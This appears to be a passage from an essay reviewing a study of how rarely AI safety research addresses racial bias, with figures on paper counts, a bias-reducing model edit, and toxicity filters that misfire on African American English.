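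### Does general safety work reach the victims of bias?

Silva and Oduro give a reason to doubt that general safety research will reduce bias when nobody aims it at bias, even if the two problems share causes. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of those only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

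Part of this result comes from their definitions. They classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem, and they acknowledge that this moves much research on race out of the safety category. They also read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a racial comparison that appeared only in the body of a paper. To rely less on their definitions, they looked at the words researchers used. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

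Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people, and they trace this to a long history of treating white, wealthy Westerners as the model of humanity. Their counts are stronger evidence of the omission than of its cause. The papers they counted rarely addressed catastrophe either. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, concerned control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. About 72% concerned interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training, which could in principle help with both problems.

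A method can help Black people even if the paper that introduced it never mentions them. Karvonen and Marks based their edit on general research into models' internal workings, but they applied it to race and gender and compared the results for different applicants. Without that comparison, nobody would have known whether the edit reduced discrimination, had no effect or made it worse.

Safety papers rarely include evidence that could answer such questions. Only 0.8% drew on systems in use, and 0.4% audited one, compared with 4.8% and 4.9% of ethics papers. A developer who measures only how often a model produces toxic language can count a new filter as a success while it silences speakers of African American English. Researchers discovered that harm by testing the filters on the dialect.
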